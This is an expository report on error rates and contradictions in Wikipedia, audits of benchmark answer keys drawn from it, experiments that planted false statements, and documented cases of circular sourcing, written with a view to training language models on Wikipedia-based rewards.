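A general accuracy review would almost certainly miss a distortion like the one in Wikipedia's history of the Holocaust in Poland. Of English Wikipedia's roughly 6.3 million articles, 25 are about one in 250,000. Even if every sentence in them were false, the average accuracy of the whole encyclopedia would hardly change. But a model trained on questions about that history would be trained on the errors repeatedly, and the errors would support one another. In Krestnikov's experiments with small models, errors that followed a common rule were much harder to filter out than random ones.

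### What error rate a developer could assume

Converting Nature's 3.9 errors per entry into a rate per claim requires knowing how many claims an entry contains, which Nature did not count. The table shows how much the rate depends on that number.

| Claims in an average entry | Share of claims in error, at 3.9 per entry |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.9% |
| 200 | 2.0% |
| 400 | 1.0% |

The share of false claims would be lower in every row, because the 3.9 figure also counts omissions. The figure dates from 2005, when Wikipedia had about 4 million articles in all languages. The McGill office has since put the number at 63 million.

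The choice of articles is another difficulty. Organisers need subjects that a specialist can review and, usually, that another encyclopedia covers, which favours well-known topics. *Wikipedia: friend or foe?* instead assessed 106 randomly chosen articles and found them objective and clearly presented overall. But a random sample may not suit a developer either, because the developer needs the error rate for the facts that the training questions cover, and those may mostly concern famous people or mostly concern minor dukedoms.

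Comparisons with textbooks or other encyclopedias treat one reference work as the truth in order to measure another. If a Wikipedia editor copied a wrong date from a textbook, a reviewer who used the same textbook would mark the date correct. Such mistakes can last a long time in scholarly work. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes how Jaroslav Hlava published a Czech article about dysentery in 1887, and a German journal printed an abstract without his name. For 50 years, medical authors cited a nonexistent "Dr. O. Uplavici", whose name was actually the article's Czech title, "O úplavici" ("About dysentery").

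No single error rate will do, but for well-known topics in English, a developer could reasonably plan for between 1% and 5% of claims to be false. This range is a planning assumption, not a measurement. Nature's count falls within it if an entry makes between 80 and 400 claims. Semnani and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts conflict with something else in the encyclopedia, which is also compatible with the range, although only one side of a conflict need be wrong.

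The results from genetics and from Holman Rector's nine entries suggest that the error rate in specialised science and history could be several times higher. For contested history and small language editions, no default rate is safe to assume, and a developer who wants to reward answers on those subjects would first need specialists to check them.

A developer can also measure the error rate directly by having people check a random sample of entries from the answer key against independent sources. If the true rate is 2%, about 750 checks would usually give an estimate within one percentage point. But a sample of that size could easily contain no question about wartime Poland.

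## Contradictions within Wikipedia and errors in tests built from it

Specialists can check only a tiny share of Wikipedia's articles. Searching Wikipedia for contradictions takes less work, and when two statements contradict each other, at least one is usually wrong. Semnani and colleagues built a system called CLAIRE to find these contradictions and used it to produce their 3.3% estimate.

### How CLAIRE finds contradictions

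CLAIRE uses a language model to check one atomic claim at a time. The model searches Wikipedia for passages related to the claim and uses the results to choose its next search. It can also look up the difference between two people with the same name or explain a technical term. It then scores the claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contradict something else, and a person makes the final decision.

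Semnani and colleagues drew 700 claims at random from English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23 as contradictions, which is 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Across the whole encyclopedia, that range would mean between 37.6 million and 121.9 million contradictory facts.

The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for contradictions that CLAIRE missed among the 656 claims it didn't flag. If it missed a third of all contradictions, the best estimate would be about 5% instead of 3.3%. This is why Semnani and colleagues call their figure a lower bound.

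They also tested CLAIRE on WikiCollide, a set of 955 claims that people had labelled consistent or contradictory. On the half reserved for testing, it classified 69.3% of the claims correctly, compared with 59.0% for calling every claim consistent. The published scores imply that CLAIRE caught about 86% of the contradictions but also flagged about 42% of the consistent claims. It often confused people who shared a name, or treated a rounded number as a conflict.

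WikiCollide is harder than a random sample, because Semnani and colleagues filtered out claims for which a simple search found no conflict. But CLAIRE helped people find the contradictions in it, so the 86% is probably too favourable. The system ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may well do better.

CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. All the articles were known to contain several contradictions, so the gain on an ordinary article might be smaller.

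### Why a contradiction is not the same as an error

CLAIRE could correctly flag either the box that dates the Châtellerault dukedom to 1492 or the sentence that dates it to 1515, because they contradict each other, but only the box is wrong. If every contradiction paired one true statement with one false one, half of the contradictory statements would be false, or about 1.6% of all facts. If each false statement contradicted several true ones, the share would be lower.

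Some conflicting statements may both be right. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compared answers from Wikipedia's tables with answers from Wikidata. A table lists Dakar's elevation as 22 metres and Wikidata lists it as 10, possibly because the figures refer to different places in the city.

CLAIRE also misses errors that every passage shares and errors in facts that Wikipedia mentions only once, so the share of false statements could be higher or lower than 3.3%.

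A reward would most consistently enforce the errors that CLAIRE can't find. If a verifier retrieves the box half the time and the sentence half the time, it rewards 1492 and 1515 equally often, so J is 0 for that question and training favours neither year. If every passage in Wikipedia gave 1492, the verifier would always reject 1515 and J would be −1.

### Subjects and kinds of contradiction

Semnani and colleagues sorted the 331 contradictory claims in WikiCollide by type:

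| What the statements disagree about | Share |
|---|---|
| A number, by one unit | 23.0% |
| A number, by more than one unit | 31.7% |
| Logic, such as one statement denying the other | 17.5% |
| The definition of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or the order of events | 7.9% |
| The identity of a person, place or organisation | 6.0% |
| The category something belongs to | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

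Numbers account for 54.7% in total, and many of the off-by-one cases involve years. In one of the larger discrepancies, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer says his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's article gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year.

These shares may not hold for Wikipedia as a whole. Bayer (2025) points out in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* that the claims come from a list of especially important articles, and that the selection deliberately favoured likely contradictions. Conflicting numbers may also be easier to spot than conflicting descriptions. The pattern still matters for training because factual questions often ask for numbers and dates. A year that is off by one is plausible, and Slocum and colleagues found that models adopt plausible falsehoods more readily.

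Semnani and colleagues report the highest rate of contradictions in history (17.7%), followed by everyday life (16.9%) and the social sciences (14.3%). The rate was 9.4% in technology and 5.6% in mathematics. These can't be rates of confirmed contradictions in the random sample, because even the lowest exceeds the overall rate of 3.3%. Their chart labels the claims "potentially inconsistent", which could mean that CLAIRE flagged them, but most of the rates are also well above the 6.3% of sampled claims that it flagged.

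The order of the subjects is therefore more informative than the percentages. It supports the suspicion, raised by Holman Rector's nine entries, that Wikipedia is less reliable on history than on technical subjects.

### How contradictions get into tests

Semnani and colleagues also looked for contradictions in two widely used tests built from Wikipedia.

FEVEROUS is a collection of claims, each labelled according to whether Wikipedia's text and tables support or refute it. Wikipedia also contained passages that contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported, so those labels depended on which passage the test's creators had used. This rate may be higher than the 3.3% for individual facts partly because one claim can combine several facts. If 3.3% of facts are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia, about 6.5% of claims that combine two unrelated facts would include at least one contradicted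 fact.

AmbigQA is a set of questions designed to have unique answers. Semnani and colleagues turned each question and its answer into a statement and found that 4.0% of these statements contradicted something else in the same copy of Wikipedia.

The Châtellerault example comes from FEVEROUS, published in 2021. Bayer found the box still uncorrected in December 2025, shortly after Semnani and colleagues presented their paper. The error had apparently lasted at least four years.

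### Audits of answer keys

An answer in a test's answer key may still be right when another passage contradicts it, so measuring how many answers are wrong requires checking them against other sources. OpenAI's researchers did this for part of SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how two people independently answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The researchers kept a question only if the answers matched.

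A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The grader was mistaken about 15 of these, and the third person had made errors in another 13. The other 28 revealed real problems, such as ambiguous questions or conflicting sources. For instance, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

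Jason Wei and colleagues therefore estimated SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%. But all three people may have relied on the same page, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Every question also needed a source from a second website, which is a useful check unless that website copied Wikipedia.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Most of the questions they dropped were duplicates, came from publishers that restrict use of their pages, or covered overrepresented topics. But they also compared 1,218 remaining questions with the original sources and new search results, and removed 145 (12%) because the sources disagreed or the question was ambiguous.

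The 12% is higher than OpenAI's 3% probably in part because Haas and colleagues had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong. A question appears difficult when a model answers it correctly but the answer key is wrong, so selecting difficult questions can concentrate the errors in a key. Comparing sources removes some of these errors, but not those that every source repeats. Haas and colleagues note that established encyclopedias are prominent among the remaining sources.

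Some checks use only Wikipedia. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists, reviewers compared 481 reference answers with the Wikipedia tables they came from. This catches copying mistakes, but an answer of 1492 taken from the Châtellerault table would pass.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) grades AI-written articles against Wikipedia articles that editors have rated as good, and attributes conflicts to errors by the AI system or in its sources. One system had a conflict rate of 24.69% with Wikipedia but only 2.94% with the sources it cited. Wikipedia's mistakes are unlikely to explain most of that gap, but the score doesn't separate them from the system's mistakes.

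### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Recent models are accurate enough to expose errors in answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished physics problems with solutions from experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several wrong, but the researchers went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the experts corrected these, the model's answers turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

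*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists attributed only 19 of 308 errors in six physics tests to the model, 95 to the grading, and 194 to faulty questions or reference answers. Ansari and colleagues warn that optimising for scores on such tests could reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning.

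Historical facts, such as when a king created a dukedom, can't be checked by redoing a calculation, as physics answers can. Even so, audits of factual tests also find answer keys that reject good answers. *Delegate or Pay* (2026) examined 50 rejected answers to questions about facts in a database and found that about half of the rejections were not the AI system's fault. When asked for the actor Charlie Hunnam's most recent film, for example, the system named *Crimson Peak*, but the key listed the earlier *Pacific Rim*.

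Many of these audits mainly covered answers that had been marked wrong. Like Min and colleagues' sample of rejected claims, they therefore miss mistakes that the model and the answer key share. Such mistakes were unlikely with Chandra and colleagues' unpublished problems, because the model had little chance to learn the experts' mistakes in advance, but they are more likely when the key is drawn from Wikipedia.

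### Choosing between models with a faulty key

Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 40 of its 1,000 questions. As in the earlier example, a model that copies the key beats a perfectly truthful one. The copying model scores 100% with 40 false answers, while the truthful model scores 96%.

For less extreme models, the gap between the score and the true accuracy is

score − accuracy = share of the key that is wrong × (c − t)

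Here c is the share of the wrong entries that the model repeats, and t is the share of those questions that it answers truthfully. With 4% of the key wrong, the score can be up to four percentage points too high or too low. That is enough to reverse the order of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 960 questions with a correct key | 950 | 925 |
| Answers to the other 40 questions | All true | All match the wrong key |
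| Score | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| True accuracy | 99.0% | 92.5% |

A developer who relied on the score would choose model B, which gives 75 wrong answers, over model A, which gives 10.

*MExAS* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that search large collections. In an audit of items that agents had returned and the labels had marked as wrong, the agents were at fault in only 41.5% of cases. The paper still argues that the label errors would not affect the agents' ranking, because every agent faced the same labels.

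That is true if all the models repeat the key's errors equally often. If neither model in the table repeated any, A would score 95.0% and B 92.5%, the right order. But a model trained to agree with Wikipedia is likely to repeat more of the errors in a key drawn from Wikipedia than a model trained on other sources. The ranking is then least trustworthy when a developer compares two such models to decide whether a Wikipedia-based reward worked.

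Errors in the answer key have little effect when scores are far apart. When Haas and colleagues tested models without web search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 followed with 52.3, so a few bad entries would matter less than the many questions both models got wrong. With search, however, models scored nearly perfectly. At that level, the remaining errors in the key can decide the ranking, and a model can reproduce them by reading the page that supplied the answer.

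On the 1,000-question test, a model that scores 98% must have repeated at least 20 of the 40 wrong answers in the key. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score. Among high-scoring versions, this favours those that repeat the key's errors, even if training never rewarded them for it.

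## Experiments that inserted text into Wikipedia

An error in Wikipedia can enter a training snapshot only if it is there when someone makes the copy, and spread to other publications only if their writers see it. Several people have planted false statements in Wikipedia to find out how long they last. MIT researcher Neil Thompson and his co-authors instead added accurate articles and measured whether scientists and judges picked up the articles' wording.

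### Planted errors

In August 2004 Alexander Halavais, who taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo, made 13 false changes, some obvious and some subtle, to 13 Wikipedia articles. He planned to correct any that remained after a couple of weeks, but editors undid all 13 within hours, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia proves its amazing self-healing powers* (2004). A few weeks later another tester, Frozen North, inserted five errors over five days, and all five remained until the tester removed them, according to *Wikipedia != Authoritative?*.

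Halavais had posted his errors under one pseudonym. Wikipedia lists each user's edits together, so an editor who noticed one error could easily have found the other 12. His result may therefore reflect one or two discoveries, not 13.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to avoid this problem in a larger test in late 2007, described in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008). To study how often editors quickly correct small inaccuracies, he added invented details, which he called fibs, to articles about philosophers and waited 48 hours. Of the 36 fibs in his raw data, published as *Fibs in Wikipedia*, editors removed 15, marked three as needing a citation and left 18 alone.

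Despite his precautions, finding one fib sometimes led editors to others. Two editors made six of the 15 removals, each undoing three fibs in a row. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, gives 20 to 25% as the share caught by editors on "vandal patrol", who look through a user's other changes.

Editors caught 17 of the 36 fibs in the first 24 hours, but only one of the remaining 19 in the next 24. They caught another by luck shortly after the test period. A vandal had filled part of the article on David Hume with obscenities, and the editor who cleaned up noticed the nearby claim that Hume used to wrestle with local sportsmen.

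Absurd claims sometimes fared as well as believable ones. Editors removed a story about Hegel running naked through a house while reciting the Lord's Prayer in Latin. They left claims that Karl Popper thought nothing prepared the mind for philosophy like milking a cow and that Salomon Maimon had died of a dueling wound.

Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, using 33 of the original fibs word for word. This time he added them one at a time from various internet addresses. Editors corrected 12 of them (36%) within 48 hours, according to the result quoted in *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2023). This is the same percentage as Magnus's adjusted figure for the first test. With only 33 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement over the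 15 years.

Gregory Kohs, a former editor and a critic of Wikipedia, left his errors in place for longer. *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) quotes his report that 63% of the false statements he put into 30 articles lasted for weeks or months. One of the statements was that the body causes the pain of inflammation by releasing rhyolite, a volcanic rock. A Washington Post story reprinted on the news site IOL instead gives the number of articles as 31, with half of the errors still undiscovered after more than two months.

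Kohs counted more than 125,000 views of the pages with three of his errors. Heavy traffic therefore doesn't guarantee a correction, although many of those visitors may never have reached the false sentence. According to the story on IOL, editors corrected an error about an obscure canal in New York but missed others about Ecuadorian customs, Indian legends and Japanese history. The story links this to the editors being mostly young, white Western men. It also gives a figure of about 12,000 experienced editors for 4.8 million English articles, or 400 articles each.

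### How long hoax articles survived

These tests are small, and their authors chose which errors to plant. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, planted nothing. They studied 21,218 articles about invented people, things or events that editors of English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. A trusted editor checks each new article, usually within an hour of its creation, and Kumar and colleagues measured how long after this check somebody flagged the hoax:

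| Time since the check | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

The longer a hoax had lasted, the more likely it was to survive further. A new hoax had a 1% chance of surviving for a year, but one that had survived for a day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. This is because editors remove the crude hoaxes almost at once, leaving mostly well-made ones, not because a hoax becomes more convincing with age.

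Kumar and colleagues compared 301 successful hoaxes with genuine articles and with hoaxes that failed the first check. The successful hoaxes lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. Their median length was 134 words, compared with 71 for genuine articles created on the same days. The successful hoaxes also looked more like Wikipedia articles than the failed ones did, with a median of 11 links to other articles compared with zero.

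Some hoaxers seem to have mentioned their subjects in other Wikipedia articles shortly before creating the hoaxes. Among successful hoaxes that other articles already mentioned, about 24% were first mentioned less than an hour before the hoax appeared, compared with under 5% of genuine articles. Users without accounts added 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes and 19% of the first mentions of genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers, creating an appearance of independent support.

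Good formatting also misled people in an experiment by Kumar and colleagues. Participants who saw a hoax beside a genuine article, and could not search the web, identified the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that also used the author's editing history and mentions in other articles reached 86%. Length and formatting are even weaker evidence that an article is genuine now that a language model can produce both.

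The survival figures include only hoaxes that somebody eventually found, so the longest-lived ones may be missing. In 2008 a performer wrote a biography of an invented composer, Jacob Isaacson, for a film festival, and it lasted 17 years with less than one human view a day. The study also leaves out false statements in genuine articles, such as the 1492 in the Châtellerault table, because Wikipedia has no label for marking a single fact as a hoax.

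False statements added to existing articles may well last longer than whole hoax articles. Only 8% of the hoaxes survived the first day after the routine check that new articles go through, while 64% of Magnus's 2022 fibs survived two days. New sentences in existing English Wikipedia articles usually appear without such a check.

Some other editions hold back changes by inexperienced users until a trusted editor approves them. Bayer's column also describes a study of this system in 17 language editions, which found it very effective at keeping poor contributions out of public view. But the approving editors mainly look for vandalism and obvious mistakes, so a believable wrong date could still get through.

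### Why a snapshot contains the errors that last

Quick removal of most errors is compatible with a large stock of old ones. Imagine an encyclopedia that gains 100 errors every day. Ninety last an hour, nine last 30 days and one lasts 1,000 days. Once additions and removals balance, the number of each kind present at any moment is the number added per day multiplied by how many days each one lasts:

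| How long the error lasts | Added per day | Present at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90 | about 4 |
| 30 days | 9 | 270 |
| 1,000 days | 1 | 1,000 |

In this example, editors remove 90% of errors within an hour, but the encyclopedia still contains about 1,270 errors at any time. Nearly four-fifths of these are of the longest-lasting kind, which makes up only 1% of the errors added. The numbers are invented, although the first row matches the share of hoaxes that editors flagged within an hour.

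A snapshot taken on any day will therefore contain few of the short-lived errors and nearly all of the old ones. Even the few short-lived errors it contains can do harm. If a vandal had changed a date just before *KnowRL*'s snapshot and an editor had restored it an hour later, the model could still have been rewarded for repeating the false date throughout training.

Most long-lived errors are probably in articles that few people read. The hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, close to the 3.5 for genuine articles. But 24 of the hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them, which gave many writers a chance to repeat them.

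### New chemistry articles and later papers

In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2018) ran a randomized trial to test whether writers use what they read on Wikipedia. They commissioned articles on 43 chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. Zastrow (2017) reports that PhD students wrote the articles and that a random half went online in January 2015. The researchers kept the other half offline as a control group.

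They then compared the wording of both halves with later papers in journals published by Elsevier. A discovery could also make a term popular among chemists, but that should affect both halves equally, so any extra resemblance to the published half would come from Wikipedia. This comparison required the researchers to write the control articles in full, even though they would not publish them.

Thompson and Hanley found such a resemblance and estimate that Wikipedia influences about one in every 830 words in related papers, or about six words in a paper of 5,000. They also looked for the pattern across thousands of existing Wikipedia articles, but could not rule out that a scientific breakthrough had prompted both the article and the later papers. The trial is stronger evidence, though it covers only 43 topics in one science.

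Readers of the papers would rarely see this influence. Thompson and Hanley cite a finding that only 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly. Universities discourage such citations, and a researcher who finds a fact in an encyclopedia may reasonably decide that it is too well known to need a citation. A Wikipedia editor who later cites the paper would then have no sign that part of it came from Wikipedia.

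The trial also found that papers gained academic citations when Wikipedia listed them as references. If an editor cites a weak paper, the listing may help it look better established.

### New articles about Irish court cases

Legal judgments are a harder test, because judges are supposed to rely on the law and earlier decisions, not an anonymous encyclopedia. Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases before Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran the trial reported in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*. They had law faculty and students write articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. They matched similar cases by area of law, year and earlier citations, then published articles on 77 of them, chosen at random, between April 2019 and May 2020.

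A Wikipedia article about a case increased citations of that case in later judgments by more than 20%, according to The Independent's *Wikipedia articles are heavily influencing judges’ decisions, study finds*. The estimate compares the change in citations after publication with the change for the 77 cases without a published article. MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* reports that the effect was particularly strong where the cited case supported the judge's argument.

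Judgments also used wording similar to that of the articles, so the articles did more than remind judges that a case existed. Their influence may have come through judges, their staff or the lawyers who prepared the arguments. Thompson and colleagues found an effect on citations only in the High Court, which handles more cases than the two courts above it. They suggest that time pressure encourages people to use a quick summary.

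The effect might be smaller in a country whose cases Wikipedia already covers well. The trial measured citations of real decisions that lower courts must follow, and it does not show that any judge reached a wrong result.

The researchers monitored the 77 published articles and saw only minor changes to style and formatting, so any mistake a student had made in describing a ruling went uncorrected during that time.

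### The unmeasured part of the path

The planted errors showed that false statements can stay in Wikipedia for months, and the two trials showed that text from Wikipedia can reach scientific journals. Wikipedia's editors accept those journals as sources, so an error that reached one could gain false support. But the trials used articles written by people trained in the subject. A chemist may adopt a clear and accurate explanation and still reject a false one, so multiplying the figure of one word in 830 by an error rate wouldn't give a sound estimate of how many false claims get into papers.

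For a false claim to return to Wikipedia with a citation, a writer has to find and believe it, a publisher has to miss the error, and a Wikipedia editor has to cite the published work. None of these experiments followed a false claim through all these steps. A wrong minor date probably spreads more easily than a false chemical mechanism, since a specialist has less reason to doubt it, but the experiments did not distinguish between kinds of claim.

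Measuring this directly would mean deceiving people who had not agreed to take part, and even brief tests have drawn objections. CommerceNet called Halavais's test a "terrible idea" but admired how quickly editors repaired the damage. When Halavais later became a vice-president of the Association of Internet Researchers, a reader objected, in a letter published in Silicon Valley Watcher, that Halavais would now speak for research ethics. Volunteers have to clean up planted errors, and readers may believe the errors before they are removed.

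Magnus limited the harm by using trivial details about dead philosophers and, in the 2022 test, by removing any fib that survived 48 hours. As a result, nobody knows how long the 21 he removed would have lasted. Kohs left his errors up for longer and then had trouble removing them. He had corrected eight of the 30 articles when an administrator blocked his account, and another editor began restoring the falsehoods on the principle that a blocked user's edits should be undone.

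Thompson's two trials avoided this problem by adding accurate articles, which improved Wikipedia. A trial that inserted false claims would have to leave them online for months and let scientists or judges rely on them, which would be very hard to justify.

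## Documented cases of circular sourcing

Other publications have repeated a handful of invented claims from Wikipedia, which then cited those publications as sources. These cases are unusually easy to trace because Wikipedia keeps the past versions of its articles with the date and time of every edit. Anyone can check whether a claim was in an article before the news story now cited for it was published.

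### The comic strip behind the word

The word "citogenesis" comes from xkcd's *Citogenesis* (2011), a comic strip that the cartoonist Randall Munroe published online on 16 November of that year. It combines "citation" and "genesis", and explain xkcd's *978*, a page on a fan site, points out the pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. Munroe's example is an invented claim that Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key in a college project. It becomes a cited fact in four steps:

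1. Someone makes up the claim and types it into Wikipedia.
2. A rushed writer looks Chu up there and repeats the claim in a news story.
3. Surprised readers flag the claim for review, and a passing editor finds the news story and adds it as a citation.
4. Other writers now have a real source, so they repeat the claim, and their articles become further citations.

The third step is the important one because the people in it are following the rules. A reader doubts the claim and asks for a source, and an editor supplies one. Until then the claim misleads only careless writers, but once it has a citation it also misleads those Munroe's flow chart labels "slightly more careful writers", who repeat only cited claims.

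In the xkcd strip's hover text, Munroe adds that a respected author had based much of a popular science book on wildly inaccurate data from Wikipedia. He doesn't name the book, so nobody can check the story, but other cases have names and dates.

### Claims that came back with a citation

The fastest case took a few days. On Sunday 8 February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's economy minister, someone added a false "Wilhelm" to the ten given names in his Wikipedia article. On Monday the tabloid Bild printed all 11 names on its front page. According to The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media*, Spiegel Online, one of Germany's leading news sites, made the same mistake because its writer had checked the name only against Wikipedia, even though a news agency had sent the correct one.

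Martin Haase writes in a 2009 essay on Wikipedia as a source of knowledge that someone immediately asked for a source for the extra name on the article's discussion page, but many journalists never looked there. An editor then removed "Wilhelm" and asked for proof. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* describes how another editor soon found a Spiegel Online article that seemed to quote the minister saying his full name. The quotation may have been real, but the writer had apparently copied the name from Wikipedia while the false version was up. "Wilhelm" went back into the Wikipedia article, with the Spiegel Online article as its source.

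The prankster revealed the trick on Tuesday in a guest post for BILDblog, a site that criticises the German press. Bild and Spiegel Online printed corrections, and by 12 February the article had the right name again, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009). The circular sourcing was complete but short-lived, because the prankster had confessed and the minister's real name was easy to find.

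On 12 July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, wrote in Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also called a "Brazilian aardvark". He had invented the name and gave no source. He had seen coatis on a family trip to Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks. About a year later he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites. The Independent and the Daily Mail both used it too. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) quotes Eric Randall's New Yorker article about the case.

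By then Wikipedia cited a 2010 Telegraph article for the claim. *Wikipedia is an error multiplier*, from Why Evolution Is True, quotes Randall's article, which reports that the name had also appeared in a book published by the University of Chicago and that a Google search found no use of it before Breves's edit. The name stayed in the Wikipedia article for six years.

Once newspapers and books were calling the coati a Brazilian aardvark, the statement that people use the name was no longer simply false, because a nickname depends on what people say. Repetition can't make a wrong birth date correct, and "Wilhelm" would have been wrong even if every newspaper in Germany had printed it for years.

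In 2008, Wikipedia cited an article in The Independent for the claim that the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen had worked for the bank Goldman Sachs. Lantrix reports in *Sacha Baron Cohen Wikipedia Entry Creates Circular References* that an anonymous user had added the claim to Wikipedia three days before the newspaper published the article. Several other British newspapers repeated the claim. When an editor tried to remove it from Wikipedia, the other editors took some convincing because the press coverage appeared to support it.

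Dates exposed that loop, and The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, recommends the same test of checking whether information existed before it appeared in the encyclopedia. Notabilias' *The source that borrowed from Wikipedia* (2026), a blog post by a consultancy that advises clients on Wikipedia articles, says that reviewers look more closely at any source published after the claim first appeared on Wikipedia. The test can rule out copying by a source older than the edit, but it can't prove copying by a newer one, which may have done its own reporting. A verifier that works from a snapshot of the current articles can't apply the test, because the snapshot doesn't record when each sentence was added.

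### Claims that only spread outward

The best-known Wikipedia hoax of 2009 did not become a full case of circular sourcing. The film composer Maurice Jarre died on 28 March, and within hours Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old student at University College Dublin, added an invented quotation to Jarre's Wikipedia article, in which Jarre called his life "one long soundtrack". Fitzgerald wanted to see whether journalists would use it. The Irish Times' *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries* reports that Wikipedia editors removed the unsourced quotation within minutes, but he put it back several times and one version stayed up for more than 24 hours.

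The Guardian's obituary of 31 March opened and closed with Fitzgerald's words, according to a correction that the Columbia Journalism Review later reprinted. The quotation also appeared in The Independent, on the website of BBC Music Magazine and in Indian and Australian newspapers. Nobody noticed for a month, until Fitzgerald emailed the publications.

Accounts of the hoax don't mention any editor restoring the quotation and citing an obituary as its source. An editor could easily have done so, because the Guardian, a respected newspaper, left its obituary uncorrected for that month. *Student hoaxes world's media on Wikipedia* (Pogatchnik, 2009) quotes a Wikipedia spokesman who advised people to look for such a quotation elsewhere too. By April, a reader who followed that advice would have found it in several newspapers. The Guardian's readers' editor gave better advice, which was to use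 only what can be traced to a reliable primary source.

In the Zhemao hoaxes, which ran from about 2010 until 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia user with the pseudonym Zhemao wrote more than 200 partly or wholly invented articles, most of them about Russian history. She used several accounts and posed as a scholar of the subject. She later said she was a housewife with a high-school education who had started by translating Russian material and had filled the gaps with her own inventions.

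Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes how Yifan, a fantasy novelist looking for ideas, came across one of the hoaxer's articles, about a huge medieval silver mine at Kashin. NextShark's *Woman caught writing fake Chinese, Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia* recounts that Yifan then found that the Chinese Wikipedia articles on such subjects were more detailed than the Russian ones and named people the Russian ones never mentioned.

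Her inventions spread, mostly within Wikipedia. The Western Journal's *Chinese Housewife Implicated in 206 False Encyclopedia Articles* reports that users translated her long article on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people into English, Arabic and Russian. Editors also feared that her falsehoods had reached articles she never edited, according to IFLScience's *Woman writes fake Russian history on Wikipedia for over a decade*. But none of these accounts describes an outside publication repeating one of her claims and then becoming Wikipedia's source for it. Instead, her articles supported one another. A reader who doubted the silver mine could follow links to other articles she had written that fitted the same story.

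### Why copies add no evidence

All these errors gained credibility because people count sources, and counting works only when the sources are independent. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report multiplies the odds by a factor:

factor = chance of the report if the claim is true / chance of the report if it is false

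Suppose a newspaper is five times as likely to report a true claim as a false one. One report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 5, and reports from three newspapers that investigated separately multiply them by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

If the second and third newspapers merely copied the first, they would have printed the claim whether it was true or false. The chance of each copy is the same in both cases, so its factor is 1, and all three reports together multiply the odds by 5 × 1 × 1 = 5. The table starts with a claim that has odds of 1 to 10, or a 9% chance of being true:

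| Reports | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 5 | 33% |
| Three independent reports | 125 | 93% |
| One report and two plain copies | 5 | 33% |
| One report and two copies by editors who check a little | 11.25 | 53% |

In the last row, each copying editor prints 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so a true claim is 1.5 times as likely to be printed as a false one. A copy from a careful publisher is therefore some evidence that a claim is true, though far weaker evidence than a separate investigation.

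Circular sourcing is worse than the case in the third row, because even the first report is a copy. A Wikipedia editor deciding whether "Wilhelm" belonged in the article had only the anonymous edit to go on. Three newspapers that had all copied the name from Wikipedia should leave the odds unchanged, but an editor who took them for independent reports would multiply the odds by 125.

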